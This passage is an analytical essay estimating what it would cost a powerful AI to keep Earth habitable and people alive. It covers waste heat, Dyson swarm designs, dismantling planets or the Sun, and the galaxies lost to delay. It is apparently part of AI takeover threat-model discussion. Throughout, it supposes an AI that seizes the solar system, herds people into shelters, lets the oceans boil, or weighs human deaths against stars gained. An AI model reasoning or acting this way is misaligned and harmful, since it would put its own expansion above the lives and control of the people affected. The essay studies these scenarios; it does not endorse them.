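Collectors in ordinary orbits can't stay out of the band, though. Every orbit around the Sun lies in a plane through the Sun's centre, so it crosses the Earth's orbital plane twice per circuit. The collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing, or else hover. Wright (2020) calculates that the outward push of sunlight balances the Sun's gravity for a sheet weighing about 0.8 grams per square metre. A collector that light could hover above the band without orbiting.

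Both designs need constant upkeep. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, warns that a swarm needs active guidance to stop one collision from setting off many more. If 1% of the collectors got stuck facing the Sun, Earth would lose 1% of its light and cool by about 0.7 °C. A custodian AI could do a lot of damage through neglect.

### Heat from industry on Earth

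Waste heat from industry on Earth warms the planet until it radiates away as much as it receives. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a formula for the result:

warming = 288 K × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1]

Here 288 K (about 15 °C) is the Earth's average surface temperature, and q is the waste heat as a share of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The Earth reflects 30% of the sunlight that strikes it and absorbs the rest, about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Waste heat equal to 1% of the absorbed sunlight raises the temperature by 0.7 K, the same as 0.7 °C. Waste heat equal to 1% of all the sunlight that strikes the Earth raises it by about 1 K.

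| Waste heat on Earth | Compared with energy use in 2019 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 × 10¹³ W, if everyone lived like people in the countries that use the most | 3 times | 0.03 K |
| 1.2 × 10¹⁵ W | 67 times | 0.7 K |
| 1.0 × 10¹⁶ W | 580 times | 6 K |
| 8.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 4,900 times | 42 K |

Balbi and Lingam chose the last two temperatures as thresholds. Models of how extinctions spread through food webs suggest that 6 K of rapid warming could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. At around 42 K of warming, water vapour rises so high that the planet starts to lose its oceans to space.

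People's own energy use would hardly matter, even if everyone were rich, but the AI's could matter very soon. An economy that doubled every year would reach the 6 K threshold about nine years after passing today's energy use. It could happen faster. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, 2026) describes a design by Damon Binder for a minimal solar power system that robots could double in weeks. At four weeks per doubling, nine doublings would take less than a year.

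The real warming would probably be greater than the table shows, because the formula leaves out feedbacks such as changes in the atmosphere. When Balbi and Lingam tested the formula on a forecast for the United States and western Europe in 2100, they got 0.36 K, while a full climate model had given 0.44 to 0.54 K.

Solar panels on the ground do less harm for the power they collect, because most of the light they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. They still add some heat because they are darker than the ground and absorb light it would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's equations, this extra heat is at most 30% of the power collected. Perfectly black panels would therefore warm the Earth by 6 K once they covered a fifth of its surface, oceans included. They would then collect about 1,900 times the energy humanity used in 2019, though real panels would turn only part of it into electricity.

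An AI that wants Earth to stay livable has to put most of its industry elsewhere once it reaches these limits. In the long run it gives up very little, since 10¹⁶ watts is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's output. It loses more if it reaches the limits before it has much industry in space.

### Heat from the collectors

Moving industry into space doesn't by itself keep the Earth habitable, even with a gap left for sunlight, because the collectors get hot and some of their heat reaches the Earth. If a complete swarm at Mercury's distance used all the Sun's light and then radiated it outwards as infrared, the Earth would receive about as much power from the swarm as it now does from the Sun, on top of its normal daylight through the gap. The Earth absorbs nearly all the infrared but only 70% of the sunlight, so q is 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, and Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 72 K of warming. If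 the AI beamed a third of the power out of the solar system, the warming would be about 52 K. The ground might warm somewhat less, since the atmosphere would absorb part of the infrared high up, but the oceans would be at serious risk either way.

A screen with a hole in the centre could block the swarm's heat and let the sunlight through, because the swarm would fill a circle 46 degrees wide in the Earth's sky, while the Sun in the middle of it is only half a degree wide. Harry describes a shade of roughly this kind, meant to protect the Earth when the Sun swells into a red giant. It would hang 500,000 kilometres from the Earth, just outside the Moon's orbit, on a tether attached to a counterweight farther out. Its radius is 350,000 kilometres, but 210,000 would be enough to cover the swarm. The shade and tether together come to about 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms, a millionth of the Earth's mass.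 The collectors could also keep their radiators edge-on to the Earth, so that the heat went in other directions.

Peters considers collectors beyond the Earth's orbit, which need no gap because sunlight reaches the Earth first. But the sphere around the Earth would heat it from every side. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, Peters finds that a complete sphere there would warm the Earth by 140 K. He rejects smaller spheres inside the Earth's orbit, because they either get too hot to work well or interfere too much with the light that reaches the Earth.

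Solar cells lose efficiency as they heat up. pv magazine reports that a sphere of them around the Sun at Earth's distance would run at about 400 K (127 °C) and could turn at most 25% of the light into electricity. A larger sphere would be cooler but need more material. Peters's compromise is a partial swarm covering 22% of a sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance, which would get 4% of the Sun's power while warming Earth by less than 3 K.

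If the AI could do no better than this, keeping the Earth habitable would leave it with 4% of the Sun's power instead of perhaps 25%, a loss of more than four fifths of its electricity. The lost power would be hundreds of millions of times greater than the sunlight that strikes the Earth. Whether the AI faces this loss depends on two separate limits, the supply of silicon and the Earth's temperature.

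The silicon limit comes from how thick the cells are. Peters's 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon comes to 0.46 kilograms per square metre, a layer about 0.2 millimetres thick, much like the cells in a rooftop panel. Armstrong and Sandberg describe Mercury as 70% metal and 30% silicate rock, and *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* puts silicon at 29% of the crust by weight. If the rest of Mercury's rock is similar, the planet has about 3 × 10²² kilograms of silicon, less than a quarter of what Peters needs. The AI would have to mine another planet, and Earth is one of the candidates. But thin-film cells are already around a hundredth as thick, and mirrors that focus sunlight onto small power plants needn't contain silicon.

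The AI has three ways to get around the temperature limit:

- It could block some of the sunlight. This would work against 3 K of warming, which the AI could cancel by dimming the Sun by about 4%. It wouldn't work against 140 K, because the heat from the sphere would be almost four times the sunlight that the Earth now absorbs. Even in total darkness, the Earth's surface would be at about 130 °C.
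- It could put the collectors farther away. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, a complete sphere would warm the Earth by only 3 K if it were about 12 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, beyond Saturn. With Peters's cells, a sphere that size would weigh as much as three Earths, which is more than all four rocky planets together. At Wright's 0.8 grams per square metre, it would take about a tenth of Mercury.
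- It could make the collectors radiate outwards. Peters already backs the cells with a black outer layer to control their temperature. If they radiated equally from both faces, the formula would give about 8 K of warming for the same swarm, so the direction of the heat probably explains much of the difference.

Radiating heat outwards protects the Earth only if the swarm has gaps. Suppose the AI coats the inner faces so that they absorb sunlight but reflect 99% of infrared, and therefore emit only 1% as much heat as black faces would. In Wright's model, heat inside a complete sphere crosses it 1/(1 − a) times on average before the surface absorbs it, where a is the share that the surface reflects. At 99%, that is 100 crossings, which cancels out the lower emission and leaves the Earth as hot as black faces would.

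With gaps, most of the heat escapes after a few crossings. By the same reasoning, a swarm at Peters's distance with this coating could cover 80% of the sphere and warm the Earth by only about 3 K. It would supply almost 15% of the Sun's output as electricity, nearly four times as much as Peters's design. But with cells as thick as his, it would need more silicon than the mass of Mercury. The temperature limit therefore depends mostly on where the AI puts its collectors and which way they face, and the AI can loosen it if it can make the collectors thin.

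### Rock and metal

If the AI leaves Earth intact, it gives up about half the mass of the rocky planets. How much that matters to the AI depends on what it wants to build.

Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm of solar collectors doesn't need the Earth. Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and launch the material into space, where factories turn half of it into collectors. The collectors send power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured light becomes usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that turning rock into a working collector takes five years. On these assumptions, the machines take Mercury apart in 31 years and remove most of its mass in the last four.

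Half of Mercury's mass could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance with 3.92 kilograms of material per square metre, equal to a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg call this ample, and expect that a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame would be enough. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) considers much heavier spheres made of habitats, with walls like a building's, at about 1,000 kilograms per square metre.

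| Swarm | Total mass | Compared with the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Wright's lightest sheets, all round the Sun at Mercury's distance | 3 × 10¹⁹ kg | 0.000006 |
| Peters's partial swarm | 1.3 × 10²³ kg | 0.02 |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm | 1.7 × 10²³ kg | 0.03 |
| Habitats all round the Sun at the Earth's distance | 2.8 × 10²⁶ kg | 47 |

The lightest swarm would take less than 2% of the asteroid belt. The Earth would supply only a fiftieth of the material needed for the habitats, so the AI would have to mine the giant planets or the Sun even if it used the Earth.

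The Earth's mass matters most to an AI that wants as much machinery as it can get, such as computers made of rock. Suppose its stock of machinery doubles every year and it has already used up Mercury. Venus, Mars, and the moons, asteroids and icy bodies in Harry's inventory, excluding the distant Oort cloud, would last it a little over four more years. Adding the Earth would extend that by slightly less than a year. That is a real gain for an AI that values each extra computer as much as the first, but it comes late, when the AI already has a great deal of machinery.

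Taking apart the Earth would also require more energy than taking apart any other rocky planet. According to Harry, permanently lifting a kilogram off the Earth takes 63 megajoules, compared with 54 for Venus, 13 for Mars, 9 for Mercury, 3 for the Moon and almost none for an asteroid. An AI that started with the material that was easiest to lift would reach the Earth last.

Heat makes this difference larger. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a critique of Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, points out that the machines on Mercury would melt if the AI sent them most of the Sun's power. If half the energy used turned into heat and the surface could get no hotter than 2,000 K, around the melting point of its rock and metal, dismantling Mercury would take over 800 years. At 4,000 K, where even the most heat-resistant materials melt, it would still take about 50. By the same calculation,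 Earth would take about 18 times as long, or 15,000 years at 2,000 K, because it takes over a hundred times as much energy to pull apart and has only seven times the surface area to cool it.

An AI might find a method that produces less heat. The critique suggests several, including using lighter collectors and starting with asteroids. Denain and Ho note that hardly anybody has worked out how hard projects like these would be, and they treat Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as a striking exception. Dismantling the whole planet would be slow, but that is little comfort to people, because the AI would begin at the surface, where they live.

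### If the AI dismantles the Sun

*On Eating the Sun* argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would want the Sun's matter more than its light. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that a computer's maximum number of calculations per second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. The Sun has the vast majority of the mass within four light years, so the essay predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. Rival AIs would do this to get ahead of each other. A single AI in charge might be more cautious about steps it couldn't easily reverse, but the essay argues that it would go ahead too, because it could later convert the machines into other machines.

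At that speed the Earth would be in danger even if the AI had no use for it. Gravity at the Sun's surface is so strong that removing a kilogram takes about 190,000 megajoules, 3,000 times as much as on Earth. For half of the Sun the total is roughly

10³⁰ kg × 1.9 × 10¹¹ J/kg ≈ 1.9 × 10⁴¹ J

The Sun takes 16 million years to give off that much energy. To finish in 10,000 years, the AI would need about 1,600 times the Sun's present output, perhaps by fusing some of the hydrogen it removed. If just 1% of this power leaked out as heat in all directions, Earth would receive 16 times as much as it now gets from the Sun. Earth would then need a very good shield or a more distant orbit.

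Slowly removing matter from the Sun would help people. The Sun is gradually getting brighter, and Harry expects this to end life on the Earth's surface in about a billion years. A lighter star burns more slowly. Harry simulates removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year, using 1% of the Sun's power and collectors made from less than 1% of Mercury. This keeps the Earth in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. *Lazarus Stars* (2022) compares this approach with moving the planet outwards and finds that removing matter takes much more energy, though the star can easily supply it. But at Harry's rate, removing half of the Sun would take 20 billion years, so an AI that wanted matter quickly wouldn't choose this approach.

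Without the Sun, the Earth would need something to orbit and something to light it. If the AI slowly removed half of the Sun's mass from the solar system, the Earth would drift to twice its present distance. If it could remove more than half at once, the Earth would fly off into space. The Earth's orbit would stay the same if the AI kept the Sun's matter inside that orbit, spread evenly around the centre.

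Light would take surprisingly little fuel. Harry proposes fusion reactors that float in the atmosphere of a giant planet, burn its helium and hydrogen, and beam their power to an array of lasers 15 kilometres wide. The lasers would give the Earth light with the same colours as sunlight, minus the harmful ultraviolet. Each kilogram of fuel releases 1.3 × 10¹⁴ joules, so matching the sunlight that strikes the Earth takes

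1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ÷ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ J/kg ≈ 1,300 kg a second

That comes to 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms over a billion years, about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass. Harry calculates that the giant planets have enough fuel for nine million billion years. People on Earth would then depend on the AI's machines every day, as they would in a habitat, and the planet would freeze if the lasers stayed off.

### When habitats take less than the Earth

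The cost of keeping the Earth habitable ranges from almost nothing to a large part of everything the AI could collect:

| What the AI gives up | Amount | Could a better design avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that strikes the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | No |
| Light through a moving gap at Mercury's distance | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output | Almost all of it, with collectors farther out |
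| Light through a permanent band | 0.7% of the Sun's output | Almost all of it, with collectors farther out |
| Power lost by building Peters's partial swarm and not a complete sphere | About 21% of the Sun's output | Most of it, with thin collectors, screens or distance |
| Industry on Earth | Anything much above 10¹⁶ W | Yes, by moving it into space |
| The Earth's rock and metal | Half the mass of the rocky planets | Only by mining the giant planets, the Sun or other stars |

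A patient AI with good engineering could reduce the energy needed to near the figure in the first row, but habitats would take far less. At today's average energy use, people in habitats would need about an eight-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and even the Ceres habitats with trees would use about a seventy-millionth of Earth's mass.

Once the AI had a swarm, it would also quickly recover the energy used to build the Ceres habitats. Collecting the sunlight that would otherwise reach the Earth would recover it in five and a half days. If keeping the Earth sunlit required a moving gap in the swarm with no collectors behind it, closing that gap would recover the energy in 16 seconds. An AI that wanted people to live comfortably, and had no other reason to keep the Earth, would therefore move them out as soon as it could build good habitats.

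Early on, keeping people on Earth would take fewer resources than moving them to habitats, because Earth already has air, soil and forests. An AI with only humanity's 2019 power supply would need 145 years to make the habitats. By the time industry on Earth reached the 6 K limit, making them would take about three months of its output. At that point the AI could move either its factories or the people off Earth. An AI that was in a hurry and cared only about keeping people alive would probably put them in bare shelters and let the planet heat up.

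## What a delay of months or years costs the AI

An AI in a hurry might let the planet heat up even if it had no use for the Earth's sunlight or rock. Keeping people safe while it built its industry might delay its departure for other galaxies by a few weeks or years. Greenblatt and Christiano both think the AI would lose far more from this delay than from leaving people the light, land and materials they used.

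A probe leaving today at the speed of light could reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light years away, but the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies past that limit. If the probe left next year instead, the limit would be about one light year closer, and the AI would never reach the galaxies in between.

A sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, so the share of galaxies the AI loses in a year is about three times the share by which the radius shrinks:

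3 × 1 light year ÷ 16.5 billion light years ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* gives the loss as about 160 billion stars a year (about 5,000 a second), which fits the lower end of Ord's range for the number of stars.

The share of reachable galaxies lost each year is a more reliable figure than the number lost. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov puts the number of reachable galaxies at only about 4 billion, so losing the same share each year would mean losing one galaxy every 16 months. Slower probes hardly change the share either. At a tenth of the speed of light, the AI could reach only a tenth as far, but each year of delay would also shorten that distance by only a tenth of a light year.

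By Ord's figures, waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and waiting 50 million years loses 1%. After 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies in our own group would still be reachable. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that humanity has no need for a "desperate rush" into space, because what matters is the share lost each year. A patient AI that measured its losses as shares could reason the same way.

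### How long it would take to spare people

In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that the delay would be about a month. He added that it would be more like hours or days on the views of Soares's institute, which expects AI to become powerful very suddenly. The faster an AI's factories multiply, the less time it needs to make up for a delay.

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industry by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. A reader thought this overlooked a big early choice. The AI could start building a Dyson swarm from the Earth's material at once, or leave the Earth mostly working and begin with the Moon and then Mercury. The reader expected the second option to cause delays that would be hard to avoid.

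Greenblatt replied that the AI could build at full speed on Earth until it had enough factories to make shelters. It would then move people in, pausing construction if the environment became too dangerous in the meantime, and continue building. The delay would last only as long as it took to round people up and house them, which he again estimated at probably under a month, at least if AI progress was fast. He estimated separately that leaving the Earth undamaged and growing mostly in space would delay the AI by less than three years, and probably less than one.

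The gap between these two figures is the closest thing to a published estimate of how much longer the AI would be delayed if it let people flourish on Earth instead of only surviving in shelters. If shelters take a month and an intact Earth takes a year, the extra delay is 11 months. But Greenblatt gave upper limits, and subtracting one upper limit from another doesn't give a reliable difference. The true gap could be close to three years, or there could be none. The AI would also need the extra delay only to preserve the living Earth, since it could move people from shelters to roomy habitats later.

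Greenblatt didn't explain how he got the three-year limit, and the delay could be longer if the AI sent only a small starting kit into space, such as the square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan. At the one-third efficiency they assume, the panels would supply about 3 gigawatts, roughly one six-thousandth of the power humanity used in 2019. An industry growing from that kit alone would start about 12.5 doublings behind one that had humanity's power supply. If it doubled every year, the delay would be about 12.5 years, roughly four times Greenblatt's limit.

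The AI would do much better if its factories on Earth kept sending machinery. Suppose they have grown as large as they can without overheating the planet, and everything they make from then on goes into space. If all of it arrived and worked as well there as on Earth, total growth wouldn't slow down. If making and launching rockets used up some of the output, so that only a share *f* arrived as working machinery, the long-run delay would be

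delay = log₂(1/*f*) × doubling time

| Share of output that becomes machinery in space | Delay if industry doubles every year | Delay if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | None | None |
| Half | 1 year | 1 month |
| An eighth | 3 years | 3 months |
| A fiftieth | 5.6 years | 5.6 months |

With yearly doubling, Greenblatt's limits hold only if at least an eighth of the output reaches space, and his one-year figure requires half to get there. Today's rockets would fall well short of either share. A car costs perhaps $20 a kilogram to make and over $1,000 a kilogram to put into orbit, so only about a fiftieth of the money would go on making the car. A much larger share is physically possible, because the energy needed to lift a kilogram off the Earth for good is only about what two litres of petrol release when burned.

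This calculation probably overstates the delay, because an AI that didn't care about people would also have to leave the Earth sooner or later, and would need launches of its own. Faster-multiplying factories wouldn't shorten the most fuel-efficient trip to Mercury, which takes about 105 days, but an AI that wanted Mercury's metal would have to make that trip anyway.

Soares mentions that sparing the biosphere could also delay an AI, since burning it for fuel might let the AI develop faster and so reach a few more galaxies. From memory, he put the energy in a square metre of living things at about ten days' worth of the sunlight that falls there. An AI that already collected all the Earth's sunlight would therefore give up about ten days' supply by sparing the forests. An AI with only today's power stations could gain more by burning the forests, if it was short of fuel rather than machines.

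None of these estimates comes from a detailed plan of the kind that Denain and Ho find so rare.

### Checking the billionth

Ord's rate turns each delay into a share of the reachable galaxies:

| Delay | Whose figure | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Christiano, on the views of Soares's institute | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 month | Christiano's guess, and Greenblatt's likely limit for shelters | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
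| 1 year | Greenblatt's likely limit for an intact Earth | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 years | Greenblatt's outer limit for an intact Earth | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5.5 years | The delay that costs a billionth | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 12.5 years | Growing from a starting kit, with yearly doubling | 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

The "one billionth" claim holds for all of Greenblatt's and Christiano's delays. Even for the starting kit on Mercury, the AI gives up only slightly more than two billionths. For the 11 months between shelters and an intact Earth, it gives up 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about three galaxies.

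Greenblatt's figure for keeping people only as scanned minds looks too low. He suggested about a trillionth, which is equivalent to a delay of two days. The AI would have to scan about 46,000 people per second to get through eight billion in that time. He also told the reader that scanning everyone would cause a delay similar to that of moving them into shelters, which seems more likely.

Besides putting galaxies out of reach, a delay wastes the light of stars that burn while nobody is using them. Bostrom (2003) opens *Astronomical Waste* with this loss, writing that "suns are illuminating and heating empty rooms". The Sun has about 5 billion years of fuel left, so a year of its light is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of what remains. If other stars were similar, counting wasted starlight would roughly double the loss from a delay, bringing it to about a billionth of the total at Greenblatt's three-year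 limit. An AI that could get energy by dropping matter into black holes would hardly notice the lost starlight.

The losses from delay are enormous in absolute terms. Bostrom supposes that 10 billion people could live around each of the 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxy groups that includes ours. If each person lived for a century, a month's delay would prevent about 8 × 10¹⁹ lives, or 10 billion for every person alive today.

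That is a lot to give up for an AI that values the number of stars it can use rather than its share of them. One reader of the notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. The reader expected this AI to slow its industry rather than kill anyone. But if delay loses it 160 billion stars a year, about 26 minutes of delay would be as bad by its count as the deaths of all eight billion people. If moving people into shelters took a month, the AI wouldn't wait.

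Bostrom doesn't conclude that a civilisation should hurry. For someone who wants as many good lives as possible, he argues, cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Turned around, this gives an upper limit on what a year costs:

0.01 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10⁻⁹

So Bostrom's rougher reasoning also implies that a year's delay would lose less than a billionth of what is at stake. Both estimates are this small because the relevant timescale is billions of years.

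Bostrom's comparison also suggests that a patient AI should worry more about risk than about time. At Ord's rate, a year's delay is only as bad as a one-in-5-billion chance of losing everything. Soares argues that people left alive might build a second superintelligence. Christiano thinks guarding against people would take few resources and could keep the chance of serious trouble far below one in a billion. But a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be as bad as a delay of five and a half years. If people on an open Earth were even slightly more dangerous than people in shelters, the extra risk could be worse for a patient AI than the 11-month delay.

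### If the expansion changes

The galaxy figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Astronomers have become less sure of this. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026) reviews results from DESI, a survey that maps galaxies to measure how space has expanded, and finds a mild mismatch with the standard model when those results are combined with measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests that dark energy is changing. The expansion is still speeding up, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026).

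The expansion of the universe might not speed up for ever. *Thawing quintessence and transient cosmic acceleration in light of DESI* (de Souza, Rodrigues and Alcaniz, 2025) describes a kind of dark energy that fits the data about as well as the standard model but makes the acceleration temporary. If the acceleration ended for good, there might be no limit to how far the AI could eventually travel. Waiting a year would then waste starlight but wouldn't put any galaxy permanently out of reach.

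Dark energy could also grow stronger, which would leave the AI with fewer galaxies and less time. If the reachable distance were half what Ord calculates, a year's delay would lose the AI one part in 2.75 billion of the galaxies it could reach, instead of one part in 5.5 billion. A patient AI would still give up little by leaving the Earth to humans.

### An impatient AI

The AI's patience matters far more than the details of cosmology. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay reduces the value of everything that comes after it by 1%, which is ten million times a billionth.

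| Discount rate | Cost of a 1-month delay | Cost of a 1-year delay | Cost of a 3-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (only lost galaxies count) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| One millionth a year | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1% a year | 0.008% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% a year | 0.08% | 1% | 3% |
| 5% a year | 0.4% | 5% | 14% |

Delay can matter even to an AI that is patient by human standards. Most people would call somebody with a discount rate of 0.01% a year extremely patient. But at any rate above about one part in 5 billion a year, discounting takes away more value during a delay than the loss of galaxies does. At any rate above about 0.001% a year, a month's delay loses the AI more than a millionth of the future's value, the level above which Greenblatt doubts that tiny motives would be enough.

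Impatience also makes it more likely that people would survive without flourishing. Suppose an AI discounts the future at 1% a year and is willing to give up 0.1% of everything it values for people. Waiting a month to shelter people would lose it 0.08%, just within that limit, but waiting a year to keep Earth intact would lose it 1%, ten times the limit. The AI would shelter everyone and let the oceans boil, and people could only hope for better living conditions later.

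A patient AI with the same budget would accept millions of years of delay, because by Ord's figures it takes about 5 million years to lose a thousandth of the reachable galaxies.

If the AI discounts the future at 1% a year, even Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is too far away to be worth anything today, so the AI would care mostly about the Sun and nearby stars over the next few centuries. Leaving humans the Earth's sunlight would still lose the AI less than a billionth of the Sun's output, while a year's delay would lose it about 20 million times as much.

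The discount rate also changes Bostrom's comparison between speed and safety. At 1% a year, cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of about one year instead of 10 million years. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold with some discounting, but it couldn't hold at 1%.

### A month late, 6% smaller

A patient AI's industry can fall noticeably behind while it loses almost nothing in the end. If the industry doubles every year, a one-month delay makes it smaller at any given date by

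1 − 2^(−1/12) ≈ 5.6%

If the AI's industry doubles every year, a one-year delay leaves it at half the size it would have reached without the delay, and a three-year delay leaves it at an eighth. The same delay has a larger effect when growth is faster. A one-month delay makes industry about 1% smaller if it doubles every four years, 21% smaller if it doubles every three months, and 50% smaller if it doubles every month.

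These losses don't add up over time, and they disappear once there is no room left to grow. If an AI fills the solar system with collectors a month late, it loses a month, not 6% of the solar system, unless a rival claims the space first.

The heavy early burden of looking after people also amounts to a delay. If the AI's output doubles every year, feeding everyone delays it by about five days, and keeping everyone comfortable on half of its starting output delays it by a year. At Ord's rate, the AI loses about 3 × 10⁻¹² of the reachable galaxies by feeding people and 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ by keeping them comfortable. The same support that takes half of the AI's output at the start therefore reduces what it could ever reach by a five-billionth.

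### When sparing the Earth causes no delay

The delay could be zero if the AI grew in space while people stayed on Earth. Machinery in space would have to multiply as fast as it would have on Earth, which is the case in the top row of the table of launch shares. With yearly doubling, the AI would have about nine years to build up its factories in space before waste heat on Earth reached the 6 K limit, so it might not need to overheat the planet.

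Collectors around the Sun needn't disrupt people's lives early on either. *Welfare Biology and AI* calculates that the Earth's sunlight would stay almost unchanged through year 27 of building Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm. Most of the dimming would come in the last two or three years, so the AI would have decades to arrange the collectors to let enough light through.

Sparing the Earth can delay the AI in reaching distant galaxies only if it delays the launch of the probes. A comment on *On Eating the Sun* makes a similar argument that taking the whole Sun apart centuries from now probably wouldn't let the AI reach the edge of the reachable universe much sooner. By then the AI could have built its industry from another star, or from a thousandth of the Sun's matter.

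The AI might also have to wait for other reasons. If it needed two years to design and test its probes, it could spend one of those years making people safe without launching them any later. Ord points out that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the probes even one part in 5 billion faster, so a patient AI might well choose to spend years on testing.

If the AI could grow its industry in space without slowing down, it would save time by letting people keep the Earth and stay where they were rather than rounding them up. Moving eight billion people into shelters within a month would mean housing about 3,000 of them every second.

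## Growing families and room to live

The estimates so far assume that the AI looks after about eight billion people for as long as it rules. Having children is the only part of a good life that can change that number. A woman who likes company, long walks and singing in a choir needs about as much food and power one year as the next. If she has three children and each of them has three, she has nine grandchildren who need food and homes and may want children too.

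If people lived ordinary lifespans in shelters and had no children, the last of them would die within about 120 years, and the AI could take back everything it had set aside for them. Any resources it uses for humans after that are part of the extra cost of letting them flourish.

### From 1% of the Earth's sunlight to the whole Sun

Suppose each person goes on using about 2,200 watts, as the average person did in 2019, and the population grows by a fraction *g* each year. Humanity's power use starts at 1.8 × 10¹³ watts and reaches any higher level after

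years = ln(level ÷ 1.8 × 10¹³ W) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

At 1% a year, slightly faster than the world's population grows now, people would use 1% of the sunlight that strikes the Earth after

ln(1.7 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.8 × 10¹³) ÷ ln(1.01) ≈ 460 years

The waste heat would then warm the planet by about 1 °C. After about 3,100 years, people would need the Sun's whole output.

Growth has been faster than that. In the mid-20th century, the world's population was doubling every 37 years, or growing about 1.9% a year (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024, *Long-term population projections*).

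| Growth per year | Doubling time | Years to 1% of Earth's sunlight | Years to all of Earth's sunlight | Years to the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 37 years | 240 | 490 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 70 years | 460 | 920 | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 4,600 | 9,200 | 31,000 |
| None | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Living standards hardly affect these dates. At 1% growth, giving everyone ten times as much energy brings each date forward by only 230 years, and cutting everyone to a tenth of today's energy postpones it by the same amount. An AI worried about growth would therefore gain little by making people poor.

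Moving to other stars doesn't help for long either. At 1% growth a year, people would need all the starlight in the reachable universe after about 7,700 years, and at 0.1% after about 77,000 years. Light takes around 100,000 years just to cross our own galaxy, so growth at either rate would have to slow long before people needed that much starlight.

### Much longer lives

If people live longer but have no more children than before, the population rises to a new level and stays there. That level is the number of births per year multiplied by the average lifespan. About 135 million babies were born in 2022. At that rate, if everyone lived for 1,000 years, the population would level off at 135 billion and use 0.17% of the Earth's sunlight. If nobody ever died, the population would grow by 135 million a year forever. People would be using 1% of the Earth's sunlight after about 5,800 years, and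 the Sun would burn out long before they needed all its light.

Longer lives matter far more if people go on having children throughout them. If nobody dies and every couple has two children at 100, two more at 200, and so on, the population doubles every century and needs the Sun's whole energy output in about 4,400 years. But people who expect to live for a thousand years may start families later. If every couple has four children and then stops, the population grows by about 2.3% a year when generations are 30 years apart, but only 0.23% when they are 300 years apart.

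### Fertility below replacement

The population may not grow at all. In countries where few people die young, women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep numbers steady. With 30 years between generations, the long-run growth rate is roughly

growth per year = ln(children per woman ÷ 2.1) ÷ 30

Growth of 1% a year takes about 2.8 children per woman, and growth of 0.1% takes 2.16. So if women in a population that stays the same size had about one extra child for every 16 women, the population would eventually need the whole Sun.

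In its latest projections, published in 2024, the United Nations expects the world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to the research institute IISD. More than half of all countries already have fewer than 2.1 births per woman. Down To Earth's *World population day* reports that the UN puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. Our World in Data's *Which countries have already passed peak population* counts 64 countries and territories that had passed their peak by 2026.

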